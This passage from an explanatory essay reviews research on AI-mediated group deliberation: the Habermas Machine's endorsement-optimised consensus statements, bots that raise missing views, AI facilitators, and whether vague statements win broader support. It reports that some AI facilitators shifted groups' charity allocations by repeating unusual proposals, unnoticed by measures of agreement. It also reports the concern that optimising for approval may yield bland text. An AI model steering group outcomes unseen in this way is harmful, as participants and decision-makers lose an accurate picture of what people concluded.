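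So the statements reflected the particular people whose opinions the model was given. The gap is small, perhaps because an excluded member often shares the views of someone who was included. It could also mean that much of the approval depended little on whose opinions the model had read.

### Did the groups move?

The researchers also measured whether groups were less divided afterwards. Before and after each session, participants rated a position such as "taxes are too high". Group agreement is the gap between the percentages on the two sides, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points.

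Three cohorts totaling 1,692 participants went through the full procedure, and group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. The Taipei Times (2024) equates the average gain of about eight points with four people in every hundred changing sides on an evenly split issue. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

A further 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any mediation, and their groups' agreement did not change, so seeing other views was apparently not enough to increase agreement. However, the effect may come from private mediation in general rather than from the machine, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where participants preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's.

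In the survey after each round, 60.3% of responses reported no change in view, and 30.1% reported a move closer to the group's view. Yet in 66.6% of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text did. Many people evidently accepted the group's wording without thinking that they had changed their minds. The machine may have put their view better than they had, or its statement may have been broad enough to fit several views, but the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

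Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform. To check the results on a more representative sample, the researchers and the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that helps organise citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who mirrored the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. These participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks and considered nine questions. Endorsement was similarly high, and group agreement rose again.

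Views moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population and from 39% to 51% for making it easier to enter the UK as an asylum seeker. The evidence for the increases on the minimum wage, net zero and national pride was weaker. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts.

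These results count in the machine's favour, because people shifted their positions on fairly definite policies. But the researchers called this analysis exploratory, and the event omitted the expert testimony and fact-finding of a normal citizens' assembly. Participants shifted without learning much about the issues beyond what they read in the group statements.

### How much dissent gets in

Movement towards agreement could mean that people were shifting to the majority side. Opinion did move somewhat in that direction, with the majority side growing in 29–32% of rounds and the minority side in 20–26%. To measure how far the statements favoured the majority, the researchers converted each opinion and statement into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they then used these numbers to place every opinion and statement along a line from a plain "disagree" to a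 plain "agree".

The group statement nearly always fell between its members' most extreme opinions. The researchers then calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would produce the statement's position. In divided groups, the minority averaged 29% of the members, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36, so the minority had more influence than its size alone would give it.

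Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64–68% of choices. They might have been rewarding their own extra effort, so the researchers gave another 245 people revisions written with and without access to their critiques. Groups gave higher rankings to the revisions that used the critiques. This is probably the most encouraging result in the study, because dissent changed the text and the group liked the new version better.

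The figure of 0.36 may still overstate how much of the minority's case survived. If the majority's opinion sits at +1 on the line and the minority's at −1, a minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at +0.42, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at +0.28. A model could shift a statement that way by adding what the minority wants or by removing what the majority wants. A vague statement would presumably also sit near the middle, so this measure can't distinguish a compromise from an evasion.

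The outside raters' verdict does not settle the matter either, because they never saw a version that critics had improved. They judged statements from the comparison with human mediators, which had no critique round.

Melanie Garson, an expert in conflict resolution at University College London, told the Taipei Times that some minorities might be too small to influence a group statement even though the result affects them most. With five people to a group, many groups would include no one from such a minority.

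### What one statement commits people to

Bakker and colleagues print a statement that their 2022 system wrote for three people who were asked whether to lower speed limits. They chose the statement at random from those the system wrote for groups of three that were divided on their question.

The first person thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The second wanted lower limits because fast driving causes pollution and deaths and saves little time. The third was mostly content and liked the reduced limits near schools and parks.

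The statement begins, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It then calls for stricter enforcement, especially where there are many pedestrians, and for more education about how speeding affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

This has more content than the line about a welcoming Mill Lane. It answers the question with a no, so a transport department would know to leave the limits alone. The request for enforcement specifies where but not how much. The request for education requires little of anyone, and none of the three had asked for it.

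The bigger problem is that the answer may be wrong for this group. Two of the three wanted lower limits at least in built-up areas, and the third approved of them near schools. They may have been close to agreeing on a concrete proposal, slower traffic where people walk. But the statement endorses the existing limits, and a reader would not guess that anyone had wanted lower ones. It keeps the second person's point about pollution but uses it to support education, when that person had offered it as a reason to lower the limits. A position can evidently be separated from its reasons even when the reasons are still in the text.

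This is a single draft from the older system, and a round of critiques might well have improved it. The explainer *Habermas Machine* describes a full session from the 2024 study, in which a group discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The first winning statement acknowledged possible benefits but mainly opposed compulsion, and suggested that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout. The drafts written after the critiques changed only minor details. Four of the five members ended up opposed to fining people who don't vote, and the fifth still disagreed.

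None of the participants had proposed the investment in turnout. It is a sensible compromise, and the group voted for the statement that contained it. But a minister who read that statement as a report of the views people had brought to the discussion would be wrong about where the idea came from.

### How hard the machine optimizes

Picking the best of 16 drafts is a fairly limited search for approval, so Goodhart's law may have had little effect here. Tessler and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by comparing versions with and without the extra training of the generative model, and with and without the simulated election. In their 2026 paper, they report that the election contributed most to high endorsement. In the 2022 system, by contrast, selecting among drafts added less than the extra training. The 2024 result shows that choosing text by predicted approval raises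 actual approval, but it doesn't show how the text changes when the search is much more intense.

In a follow-up, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) ran the Habermas method with a newer model, Gemma 2, and varied the number of candidate statements from 1 to 50. It scored statements by how surprising a language model would find them if they came from the group member they suited least, so lower scores are better. The score was 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with fifty, with no clear trend in between. A simpler method that generates several statements and keeps the best did better at every number tried. No people rated the statements, and the score doesn't measure blandness, but the results give no sign that more candidates help the Habermas method serve the least satisfied member better.

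A stronger model would not necessarily fix this. The 2024 study also tested how well Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's most capable models, could predict participants' rankings. It did worse than the machine's reward model, which was far smaller but trained for the task. Current models may predict much better. That would reduce errors in predicting what people will endorse, but it would not make their endorsements reflect their considered judgement any better.

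### Members who never meet

Members of these groups learned one another's reasons only if the machine included them in a group statement, so reasons can get lost during the process as well as in the final text. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a technology ethics researcher, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that automated consensus-finding without human interaction isn't deliberation. He points out that the study measured agreement and endorsement but not whether people came to respect or understand their opponents. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), adds that the design reduces participants to writing opinions and rating statements.

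The developers accept part of this. At a public event described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" and suggested combining it with traditional discussion. Keeping people apart also prevents anyone from dominating the conversation, and people may be franker when no one is watching. According to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues, participants frequently reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. Those answers weaken Sætra's criticism a little, but people can learn about a view without coming to respect those who hold it.

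*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. People in that study did not see any AI output. If the reluctance carried over to real consultations, sceptics' opinions would be missing from the Habermas Machine's input, and high endorsement among the remaining participants would be weaker evidence of what the public thinks.

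Participants also have to read, write and come back for each round, so faster mediation doesn't remove the limit on their attention. *Habermolt* argues on this basis for AI representatives that take part on people's behalf, which would leave even less direct contact between citizens.

### From five people to a thousand

All of these results come from small groups, and group size could matter a great deal. If one person in ten objects to a concrete demand, such as the timed closure, a random group of five has a 59% chance of containing no objector, while a random group of fifty has about a 0.5% chance. A model writing for the larger group therefore has many more objections to avoid. Ranking helps to some extent, because a specific statement can win under the Schulze method without pleasing everyone, but the model has to draft such a statement first.

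In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that a machine seeking endorsement from a large group could end up writing "short, bland statements", though they do not claim to have observed this. They also point out that it is hard to check a statement based on a thousand opinions, some of which the model may have made up.

Their proposed remedy is hierarchical aggregation, which breaks one large deliberation into many small ones. They imagine 1,000 residents with a local issue to settle:

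1. The organiser divides the residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine finds a statement for each table.
2. It groups the tables into ten clusters of ten, and looks for agreement among the table statements in each cluster.
3. It then looks for agreement among the ten cluster statements, and so arrives at one statement for all 1,000 people.

The procedure produces 111 statements, and residents can inspect them at every level, which is an advantage over a single summary. If the residents at one table want a timed closure, they can include it in their statement, and a council can find it there even if higher-level statements omit it. A random table of ten has a 35% chance of containing no one who objects to the closure, so some tables could probably adopt it without opposition.

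Details could still be lost between rounds. If a concern raised at every table had a 70% chance of surviving each of three rounds, it would have only a 34% chance of reaching the final statement. A council that quotes only that statement would again be likely to miss such concerns.

Repeated majority votes can also let a minority decide the result. If each table counts as one voter in its cluster, and each cluster as one voter in the last round, six of the ten people at a table can decide its statement, six of the ten tables a cluster's, and six of the ten clusters the result. In the worst case, 216 residents out of 1,000 could outvote the other 784. Random seating makes that very unlikely, but seating people by neighbourhood might not.

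The second round also has an unsolved design question. The reward model uses a person's opinion to predict what that person will like, but in this round its input would be a statement that another model wrote for a table of ten people. It could predict the table's preferences from that statement, which is simpler but loses whatever the statement left out. It could instead use the ten original opinions, but that would bring back much of the complexity that the tables were meant to remove.

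Tessler and colleagues report no trial of hierarchical aggregation and say it needs testing in real settings. Even the first round would use tables twice the size of their experimental groups. They also suggest that common ground can take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Such statements could keep a disagreement visible at each level if the machine drafts them and people rank them above alternatives that play the disagreement down.

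## Experiments on AI that seeks agreement and AI that raises missing views

The Habermas Machine searches for wording that a group will endorse. Several recent experiments test whether software changes how people talk and what they conclude when it does other things, such as raising arguments nobody has made or asking people to explain their views. One experiment gave the machine's job to people and rewarded them for winning approval.

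### Students who wrote for approval

In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) asked 44 US university students to write the policies that would win the most support on two questions: what the minimum wage should be, and whether companies should hire domestic applicants ahead of foreign ones. Each student received $10, and those with the best-supported proposals received another $50. A leaderboard encouraged them to keep revising.

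An AI interviewer had already talked to 90 people about their lives and views. Whenever a student revised a policy, a language model used the transcripts to estimate how much each interviewee would support the new text. In a test, the model correctly predicted 82% of the positions that interviewees had reported themselves. One group of students could click on an interviewee, read a summary of that person's reasons and hear them in the person's own voice. The control group saw only the distribution of predicted support.

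A second language model scored every draft on four dimensions, using a rubric that draws partly on the Discourse Quality Index, an established way of coding political debate:

- Validity (V, 0 or 1): whether the text is a real policy statement and not nonsense.
- Specificity (S, 0 to 3): whether it offers no clear stance, a general direction, a concrete detail such as a number or condition, or several such details.
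- Justification (J, 0 to 2): whether it gives no reason, a vague one, or a complete link from a reason to a conclusion.
- Perspective acknowledgment (P, 0 or 1): whether it makes room for competing concerns.

The overall score is V × (S/3 + J/2 + P)/3. The line about a safe and welcoming Mill Lane would get zero because it is valid but earns no other marks. One of the rubric's examples of zero specificity is "Hiring should be fair to everyone". The timed closure would get 2 or 3 for specificity and 1 for its exemptions, which gives 0.56 or 0.67. It gives no reasons, so it loses a third of the available marks.

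| Average score | Heard the reasons | Saw only the support |
|---|---|---|
| Validity (0–1) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Specificity (0–3) | 1.68 | 1.57 |
| Justification (0–2) | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Perspective acknowledgment (0–1) | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Overall (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Only the difference in perspective acknowledgment was statistically significant, and it accounts for almost four-fifths of the gap in the overall score. Students who heard why people objected wrote policies that acknowledged those objections more, but the policies were not reliably more specific or better justified. Both groups justified their policies poorly, scoring about a quarter of the maximum. They had little incentive to do better, because the support score did not directly reward giving reasons.

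Both groups raised predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%. A council that saw only those figures could not tell that one group's statements took more account of other people's concerns. In interviews, some students described winning support without adding substance, and their accounts suggest that both padding and cutting can make a statement harder to object to. One member of the control group tried to sound neutral by "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". A student who had access to the reasons concluded that "the less you say, it seems better".

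This is close to a direct test of writing for approval, but every student had the same incentive, so it can't show what they would have written without one. The policies were more than platitudes, with average specificity between a general direction and a concrete detail. However, the averages cover all of a student's drafts, so the last ones could have been vaguer. Specificity differed much more by topic than by whether students heard the reasons. Among students who heard them, specificity rescaled to 100 points was 67.9 for the minimum wage and 44.0 for hiring. This may be because a wage policy usually includes a number, but students also always did that topic first and may have been tired by the second.

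The predicted approval may also have differed from real people's approval. One student added a subsidy for small businesses and complained that the model didn't account for it. If the model misses details that real voters would welcome, students trying to score well will learn to leave those details out.

### Common ground or a missing view

Students in Agora worked alone, but a 2026 experiment at Delft University of Technology put AI into live group discussions and varied its task. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues were concerned with group polarization, the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further that way after talking to one another.

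They recruited 16 students from a master's course and put them into groups of four. The groups discussed two contested Dutch policies: requiring homeowners to make their buildings more energy-efficient, and expanding offshore wind power in the North Sea. Each session had five rounds. Students chatted for two and a half minutes, then the chat froze for half a minute while the AI posted a message. Every student had one session with each of two AI systems:

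- The common-ground AI summarized what the group agreed on, noted remaining disagreements and suggested a compromise or a next step.
- The missing-view AI worked from typical profiles that the researchers had built from a national climate survey of over 12,000 people. It chose a profile whose views were absent from the discussion, showed the group a card describing that person, and raised objections from that person's point of view.

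Both systems could draw on the same collection of evidence for and against the policies, so access to evidence was not what separated them.

With the common-ground AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they had initially leaned. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four students had opposed the policy at the start. With the missing-view AI, most groups became more moderate. Fewer students moved towards their group's initial leaning than with the common-ground AI, but they were no more likely to move against it. Raising missing views seems to have kept students at their initial positions more than it persuaded them to change their minds.

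Even an accurate summary could push a group further toward the view most of its members already hold. If three of four people discussing the closure of Mill Lane oppose it, a fair summary will consist mostly of their objections, and the group will hear those objections twice.

Students rated the missing-view AI higher for broadening the arguments (5.17 against 3.98) and for easing the pressure to conform (4.50 against 3.86). With it, they were also generally more satisfied and felt they better understood the reasons behind other opinions. They rated the common-ground AI higher for finding common ground, and reported no clear difference in respect or empathy.

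A sample this small can establish very little. Even if the AI had no effect and each group were equally likely to move either way, two out of four would be the most likely result. The groups also discussed a different policy with each AI, and their starting positions differed. Xia and colleagues call their findings "descriptive rather than conclusive". The experiment is useful mainly because it compares the two tasks directly, and it would be worth repeating with a few hundred groups.

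### Missing arguments on a larger scale

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports a much larger test of AI that raises missing views, though without a common-ground AI for comparison. In two randomized experiments in the UK, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, groups of four or five people spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether healthcare should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot asked whether the group had considered an argument from the list that nobody had mentioned. Control groups had no bot.

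In the first experiment, groups with the bot averaged 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in the control groups. In the second, the control groups averaged 15.4, and groups with the bot averaged between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on whether the researchers presented it as a moderator or a participant and whether they labelled it as AI. These counts exclude the bot's own messages, but the bot supplied three arguments and the gain was only one or two, so the entire gain could have come from people taking up some of its suggestions.

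People can feel less heard even when a discussion includes a wider range of reasons. In the second experiment, participants with the bot felt they had less opportunity to contribute, although their actual shares of the conversation did not change. In most versions, they also felt the discussion was less representative. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments didn't always fit the conversation, and that a list of mainstream expert views may have left people with unusual opinions feeling less represented.

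More arguments may not improve a discussion much if nobody develops them. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people expressed for a position during discussion predicted how their group's opinion later shifted. The link was stronger when they justified their statements well, but not when their arguments were new. This is a correlation, and people may argue better for positions that are already gaining ground. If the pattern is causal, though, a bot that adds one-sentence arguments contributes novelty, which matters less than justification.

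Sometimes a person in the room holds the missing view but is reluctant to voice it. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a system that lets this person message an AI privately. The AI then rewords the objection and presents it to the group as its own. The carer on Mill Lane could use it to bring up the 8.30 visit without confronting a room full of parents. But the others wouldn't know whom to ask about the objection, and the rewording might lose the detail that made it convincing.

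### Asking people for their reasons

An AI can also prepare people for a discussion without contributing any arguments. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 people in the US, divided into 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or police use of live facial recognition.

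Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some chatted with an AI that asked what they thought, what they knew versus assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions on their own. A control group watched an unrelated video. A language model then scored the discussions with a version of the Discourse Quality Index.

Groups that had chatted with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the groups that had reflected alone. The advantage over the video groups was modest, since a randomly chosen AI group would outscore a randomly chosen video group about 59% of the time. The benefit came from groups that included both supporters and opponents of the policy. Better justification, more respect for counterarguments and more effort to build consensus may all have contributed.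 If so, people tried harder to find agreement after talking to an AI that was neutral about whether they should.

The same model, Google's Gemma 4, conducted the chats and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favoured people who had picked up its way of arguing. Li and colleagues compared the scores with another model's, and people checked a sample of 108 messages. Those checks make serious distortion less likely.

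Enríquez's working paper *Beyond argumentation* covers two experiments with 5,000 participants. An AI prompted people to set out the arguments for their own position. This moderated extreme positions on one gun policy, concerning mental health, more than reflective writing or AI help with grammar or emotions did. Enríquez and colleagues attribute the moderation to people taking other perspectives, not to better arguments. But moderation is only a proxy for good deliberation, because someone who moves towards the middle may have understood the other side or may just have become less sure.

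### Facilitators that people like

Most experiments so far have given AI a task other than seeking agreement. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI facilitators help groups agree. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation among three charities, and their choices helped determine where $7,200 of real money went.

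In the main experiment, each of 225 groups completed three rounds: one without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarized the discussion, and one with an AI that followed a list of principles. The second AI intervened when, for example, people agreed too quickly or gave no reasons. Neither AI significantly increased agreement, but there was hardly any room for an increase because the median group reached the maximum agreement score after discussion. The researchers had also told participants that groups that agreed more would have more influence over the money, so everyone had a reason to agree.

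Telling the AI facilitator to press for reasons had little visible effect on how people argued. Participants used words such as "because" and "therefore" at similar rates whatever instructions the AI had, although counting words is a crude way to measure reasoning.

Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But they did not share turns more evenly, and the three people together sent about 14 messages per round instead of 15. The argument bot did the reverse, broadening the discussion but leaving people feeling less included, so participants' sense of being heard seems to be a poor guide to what happened in the conversation.

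An earlier experiment with 204 people gave three models the same simple instructions to help groups of three reach consensus. Gemini and GPT each wrote more than 500 words per five-minute discussion, about five times as much as the three people combined. Claude Haiku wrote less than half as much as either, and participants liked it least. This result fits the concern that people mistake fluent text for useful help, though participants may have had better reasons than length for preferring the other two.

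The most worrying result is that the groups' decisions differed when they had a facilitator. The average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing one. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them. This analysis was exploratory, but it shows how an organiser who tracks only agreement could miss an AI's influence on the outcome.

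*Beyond Moderation* (Braley, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result for AI that seeks agreement. Between rounds of discussion, the system drafts a consensus statement for participants to vote on and proposes a more focused topic for the next round to refine or extend any emerging agreement. The system led to more nuanced conversations and to outcomes that participants preferred, with the strongest effects among people who started with the most extreme views.

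The second step could be the important one. On Mill Lane, residents might first agree that the street should be safe and welcoming, and the system could then ask at what times traffic makes it unsafe, so that the discussion starts from the platitude instead of ending with it. The AI's consensus statements may not be needed for this, since a good follow-up question might produce most of the benefit by itself.

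Automation does not always change the outcome. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to deliberate in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on an automated platform. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

### Knowing that it is AI

People might respond differently to any of these systems if they know AI is involved. Vuk and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by introducing the bot to some groups as "Alex (Moderator)" and to others as "Alex (AI Moderator)". The AI label did not significantly change how many arguments people raised, how evenly they took part or how well represented they felt.

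They contrast this with a survey experiment that found an "AI penalty" among a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation when AI would carry out tasks that humans could do.

The two results are compatible, because survey respondents said whether they would join, while everyone in the chatroom had already joined and was being paid. Neither experiment tested how people judge a finished consensus statement, so neither shows whether the public would trust one less if it knew that AI had written it.

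### From short chats to a whole town

Random assignment helps these experiments isolate the immediate effect of an AI's instructions. But the chatroom, charity and climate discussions lasted only five to 15 minutes, and researchers surveyed people straight afterwards, so any changes in their views may not last. No council or ministry had to act on the results, so the experiments can't show whether better-justified discussion leads to better policy. Even Enríquez and colleagues accept that the evidence shows the components can work in carefully designed settings, but not yet that they work reliably in general use.

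Some of these tools could be more useful in larger consultations. With hundreds of groups taking part, an AI could take missing views from other groups' discussions instead of from an old survey, so parents at one table would hear what traders at another had said. Xia and colleagues suggest updating their profiles in a similar way.

Scale could also magnify a facilitator's influence. If 250 human facilitators each ran one group, their leanings would differ, and many would cancel out. One model with one set of instructions might lean the same way in every group. A shift of 5.5 percentage points is hard to notice in a group of three, but if it recurred in all 250 groups, it would move the whole town's budget by the same amount.

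## Do vaguer statements win more support?

If people approve of vague statements more readily than specific ones, software that selects text by approval will tend to pick statements with little content, whoever writes them. Konya and colleagues raised this as an open problem after working with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They noted that abstract or "anodyne" statements usually win agreement across a divide more easily than specific ones. A ranking based only on agreement may therefore pass over anything concrete enough to build a peace agreement on.

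Their results only partly fit this worry. About 120 Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza voted on five demands to world leaders and five messages to residents of the region. The demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages had at least 92% agreement in every group, while the request to recognise both sides' trauma had at least 90%. Among the messages to residents, though, the more general call to recognise both peoples' right to self-determination did best, with at least 96% agreement in every group, and the call to end the occupation and settlement expansion did worst, with 84% in the least favourable group.

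Participants also ranked the statements, and the rankings were quite different from the approval results. The ceasefire ranked far above the other demands, although its approval was about the same. The call to end the occupation ranked second among the messages, despite having the lowest approval. The participants were committed peacebuilders, and the statements had already come through a search for broad agreement, so the results illustrate the problem more than they test it.

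Three members of that team later worked on a direct test, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines ambiguity as the extent to which readers disagree about what a text permits or forbids in particular cases. The researchers expected ambiguous statements to win broader support, but report no such pattern on Polis or in the Habermas Machine's statements.

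### An idea from electoral politics

The belief that vagueness wins support comes largely from the study of elections. Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, traces it to Anthony Downs, who argued in 1957 that parties try to be as ambiguous as possible to appeal to more voters. Kenneth Shepsle's *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972) modeled the idea by treating a vague candidate as a lottery over possible policies.

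Suppose one candidate for the Mill Lane council promises to close the street for exactly one hour a day. A rival promises "action on school traffic", which voters take to mean an even chance of no closure or a two-hour closure. A trader wants no closure. If the first hour would cost the shop £10 and the second another £4, the certain hour costs £10 and the gamble costs £7 on average, so the trader prefers the vague candidate. A parent who wants two hours may also prefer the vague candidate, if losing the first hour matters more to them than losing the second. The vague candidate can then win voters at both extremes against a rival in the middle.

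Vagueness wins votes this way only if voters are willing to gamble. If the second hour would hurt the trader more than the first, the trader is better off with the precise candidate. Someone who wants exactly one hour has no reason to gamble either.

In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) asked 1,001 US adults to place themselves on a seven-point scale, from a large cut in government services to a large increase, and then to choose between pairs of candidates. One candidate took an exact position, while the other covered a range, for example by promising to increase services without saying how much. Averaged over all the match-ups, respondents chose the vague candidate half the time, so vagueness did not reduce support overall.

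Party labels made vagueness more attractive. People assumed that a vague candidate from their own party was close to their own view, but they did not assume that a vague opponent was far from it. Statements on Polis have no party label, so this advantage mostly disappears. When two unlabelled candidates were centred on the same position, only 32% of people chose the vague one. This pairing is the closest match to choosing between a vague and a precise draft of the same statement. Tomz and Van Houweling suspect that it made vagueness look like a fault, because the candidates differed in nothing else.

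They also found that, without party labels, people who were unsure of their own preferences tended to like vague candidates. That could matter for online consultations, where many participants vote before they have learned much about the issue.

Later experiments have produced mixed results. Tiemann found that a blurred position neither attracts nor repels voters when they know the range it covers, but that real uncertainty about where a party stands drives them away. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas found that an unclear position on healthcare gave Kamala Harris little or no advantage over two rivals in the 2020 Democratic primary, and hurt her with some voters. By contrast, *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which vague platforms gained notable support. They were more popular with voters away from the centre when one candidate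 was a known centrist, much as in the Mill Lane election.

Voters have to choose between candidates, but participants in a public consultation on Polis can agree with both a vague statement and a precise one. Vagueness could therefore fail to win votes in an election and still raise approval on Polis, or the reverse, so we need data from deliberation itself to answer the question.

### Scoring ambiguity case by case

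Ambiguity can let a law cover technologies that nobody foresaw, or let people who share a goal put off arguing about the details, though the argument may come back later. Dong and colleagues cite Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty, which failed by about one percentage point. The wording of the question left real doubt about what a "yes" would authorise.

Their measure, called DELTA, needs a text (the "policy"), a set of concrete cases and a set of raters. It has four steps:

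1. For each case, every rater answers two yes-or-no questions: does the policy permit this, and does it prohibit it?
2. A rater who says that the policy permits the case and doesn't prohibit it gives a judgment of 1. The opposite answers give 0, and any other combination gives 0.5. A rule against using AI for homework, for example, doesn't prohibit a student from using AI to quiz herself, but it doesn't clearly permit it either.
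3. The disagreement on a case is 4m(1 − m), where m is the raters' average judgment. It is 0 when they all agree and 1 when m is one half.
4. The policy's score is its average disagreement over all the cases.

If each judgment is the probability that a rater would rule in favour, then 2m(1 − m) is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random conflict. The formula doubles this chance, which is at most one half, to give a scale from 0 to 1.

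On Mill Lane, one case might be a plan to add parking bays for shoppers. The trader thinks the statement about a safe and welcoming street permits the plan (1), the parent thinks it rules the plan out (0), and the carer can't tell (0.5). The average is 0.5, so the disagreement is 1, the maximum.

This total is the sum of the raters' own indecision and the differences between them. The indecision part is four times the average of x(1 − x), where x is each rater's judgment. Only the carer is undecided, so this part is 4 × 0.25/3 = 1/3. The part from differences between raters is four times the variance of their judgments, which is 2/3. If all three raters had been undecided, the disagreement would also have been 1, but all of it would have come from indecision.

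The timed closure does better. Everyone agrees that it permits a delivery van at 8.45, so that case scores 0. The carer's 8.30 visit is less clear, because the exemption covers disabled drivers and the carer is driving to a disabled patient. If the parent and the trader say the closure forbids the visit and the carer is undecided, m is 1/6 and the disagreement is 0.56. The closure's average score over the two cases is 0.28. A council could use the high-scoring case to find the clause that needs rewriting.

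The largest Polis conversation that Dong and colleagues studied had 515 statements. Scoring them all against 40 cases takes more than 1.2 million answers from 30 raters, so they used language models. GPT-5 wrote the cases by taking two statements at a time and inventing situations that complied with one but violated the other. It also invented the raters, in pairs with opposing interests, and a lighter model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered for each rater. The researchers chose a model that doesn't reason at length because reasoning tends to make the simulated raters' answers too similar.

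### Do simulated readers disagree like real ones?

The researchers checked the simulated scores against human judgments in one domain, campus speech. They wrote 20 university policies, ranging from platitudes about a welcoming environment to a rule modelled on the legal test for incitement, and took 20 cases from real controversies. For each policy, 30 US adults, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged all 20 cases.

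The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. At that level, the simulated scores identify the more ambiguous of two policies roughly two times out of three. They are useful for finding patterns across hundreds of statements but a weak basis for judging any single one.

Nobody has made the same check for the Polis or Habermas Machine statements, where the simulation may be less realistic. The prompts gave the models the topic and the texts but didn't mention that the Habermas Machine discussions took place in the UK. One simulated rater of British statements about prisons was a 67-year-old homeowner in Michigan who wanted the savings from smaller prisons to lower her property tax.

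Simpler measures tracked human disagreement less well. A score based on how concrete a policy's words were had little relationship with it. Language models' direct ratings of ambiguity on a seven-point scale matched it only weakly, even when the prompt included instructions to imagine cases and disagreements.

Another test shows how direct ratings can go wrong. The researchers wrote 20 policies about replacing Australia's head of state, modelled on the country's 1999 referendum. Ten sounded vague but referred to something both camps of simulated raters would understand the same way. The other ten sounded concrete but depended on a term the camps understood differently. DELTA ranked the first ten as the least ambiguous, as intended, while the direct ratings gave nearly the reverse order.

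A rule that all new commercial buildings must be "net-zero" has the same problem as the concrete-sounding policies. It sounds like a firm standard, but a developer could claim to meet it by paying for trees in another country. Polished wording can add to the problem, because a confident, technical phrase can make an unsettled question look settled. Rubrics that count stated details, such as Agora's specificity scale, could miss this too.

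The Australian test was designed to make direct ratings fail, so it can't show how often they fail on ordinary text. Dong and colleagues accept that someone could probably write policies that make DELTA fail too.

### No sign that vagueness bridges

The Polis data came from the 2015 discussion of Uber in Taiwan and three conversations that accompanied Austria's citizens' assembly on climate policy in 2022. The Austrian conversations covered energy, housing, and production and consumption. Dong and colleagues scored each statement's ambiguity and compared it with its approval in the less favourable of the two opinion groups. The main analysis kept only statements that at least 20% of each group responded to, which left 63 to 133 per conversation.

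None of the four conversations showed a significant link between ambiguity and support. The researchers then repeated the analysis with other minimum response rates, from 0 to 90%, and found no stable advantage for ambiguous statements in any conversation. In the conversations about Uber and about production and consumption, the correlations were close enough to zero to be due to chance. In the energy conversation, clearer statements did better, if anything. The correlations there were negative at every minimum rate, and the rank correlation was statistically significant for minimum rates between 10% and 40%.

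This counts against a strong version of the charge, but it can't exclude a modest effect. With 63 statements, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to stand out from chance, and with 133 it has to reach 0.17. Errors in the simulated scores make an effect harder to detect. If ambiguity as people perceive it had a correlation of 0.3 with bridging, and the simulated scores tracked human ones as well as they did for campus speech, the observed correlation would be only about 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.14. A correlation that small could easily go undetected in any one of these conversations, but it is less likely to go undetected in all four and appear reversed in one.

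Another gap is that Dong and colleagues calculated approval from agree and disagree votes alone, while the actual Polis score counts a pass as a failure to agree. If people pass more often on detailed proposals because they are unsure about them, Polis would penalise detail in a way this analysis misses.

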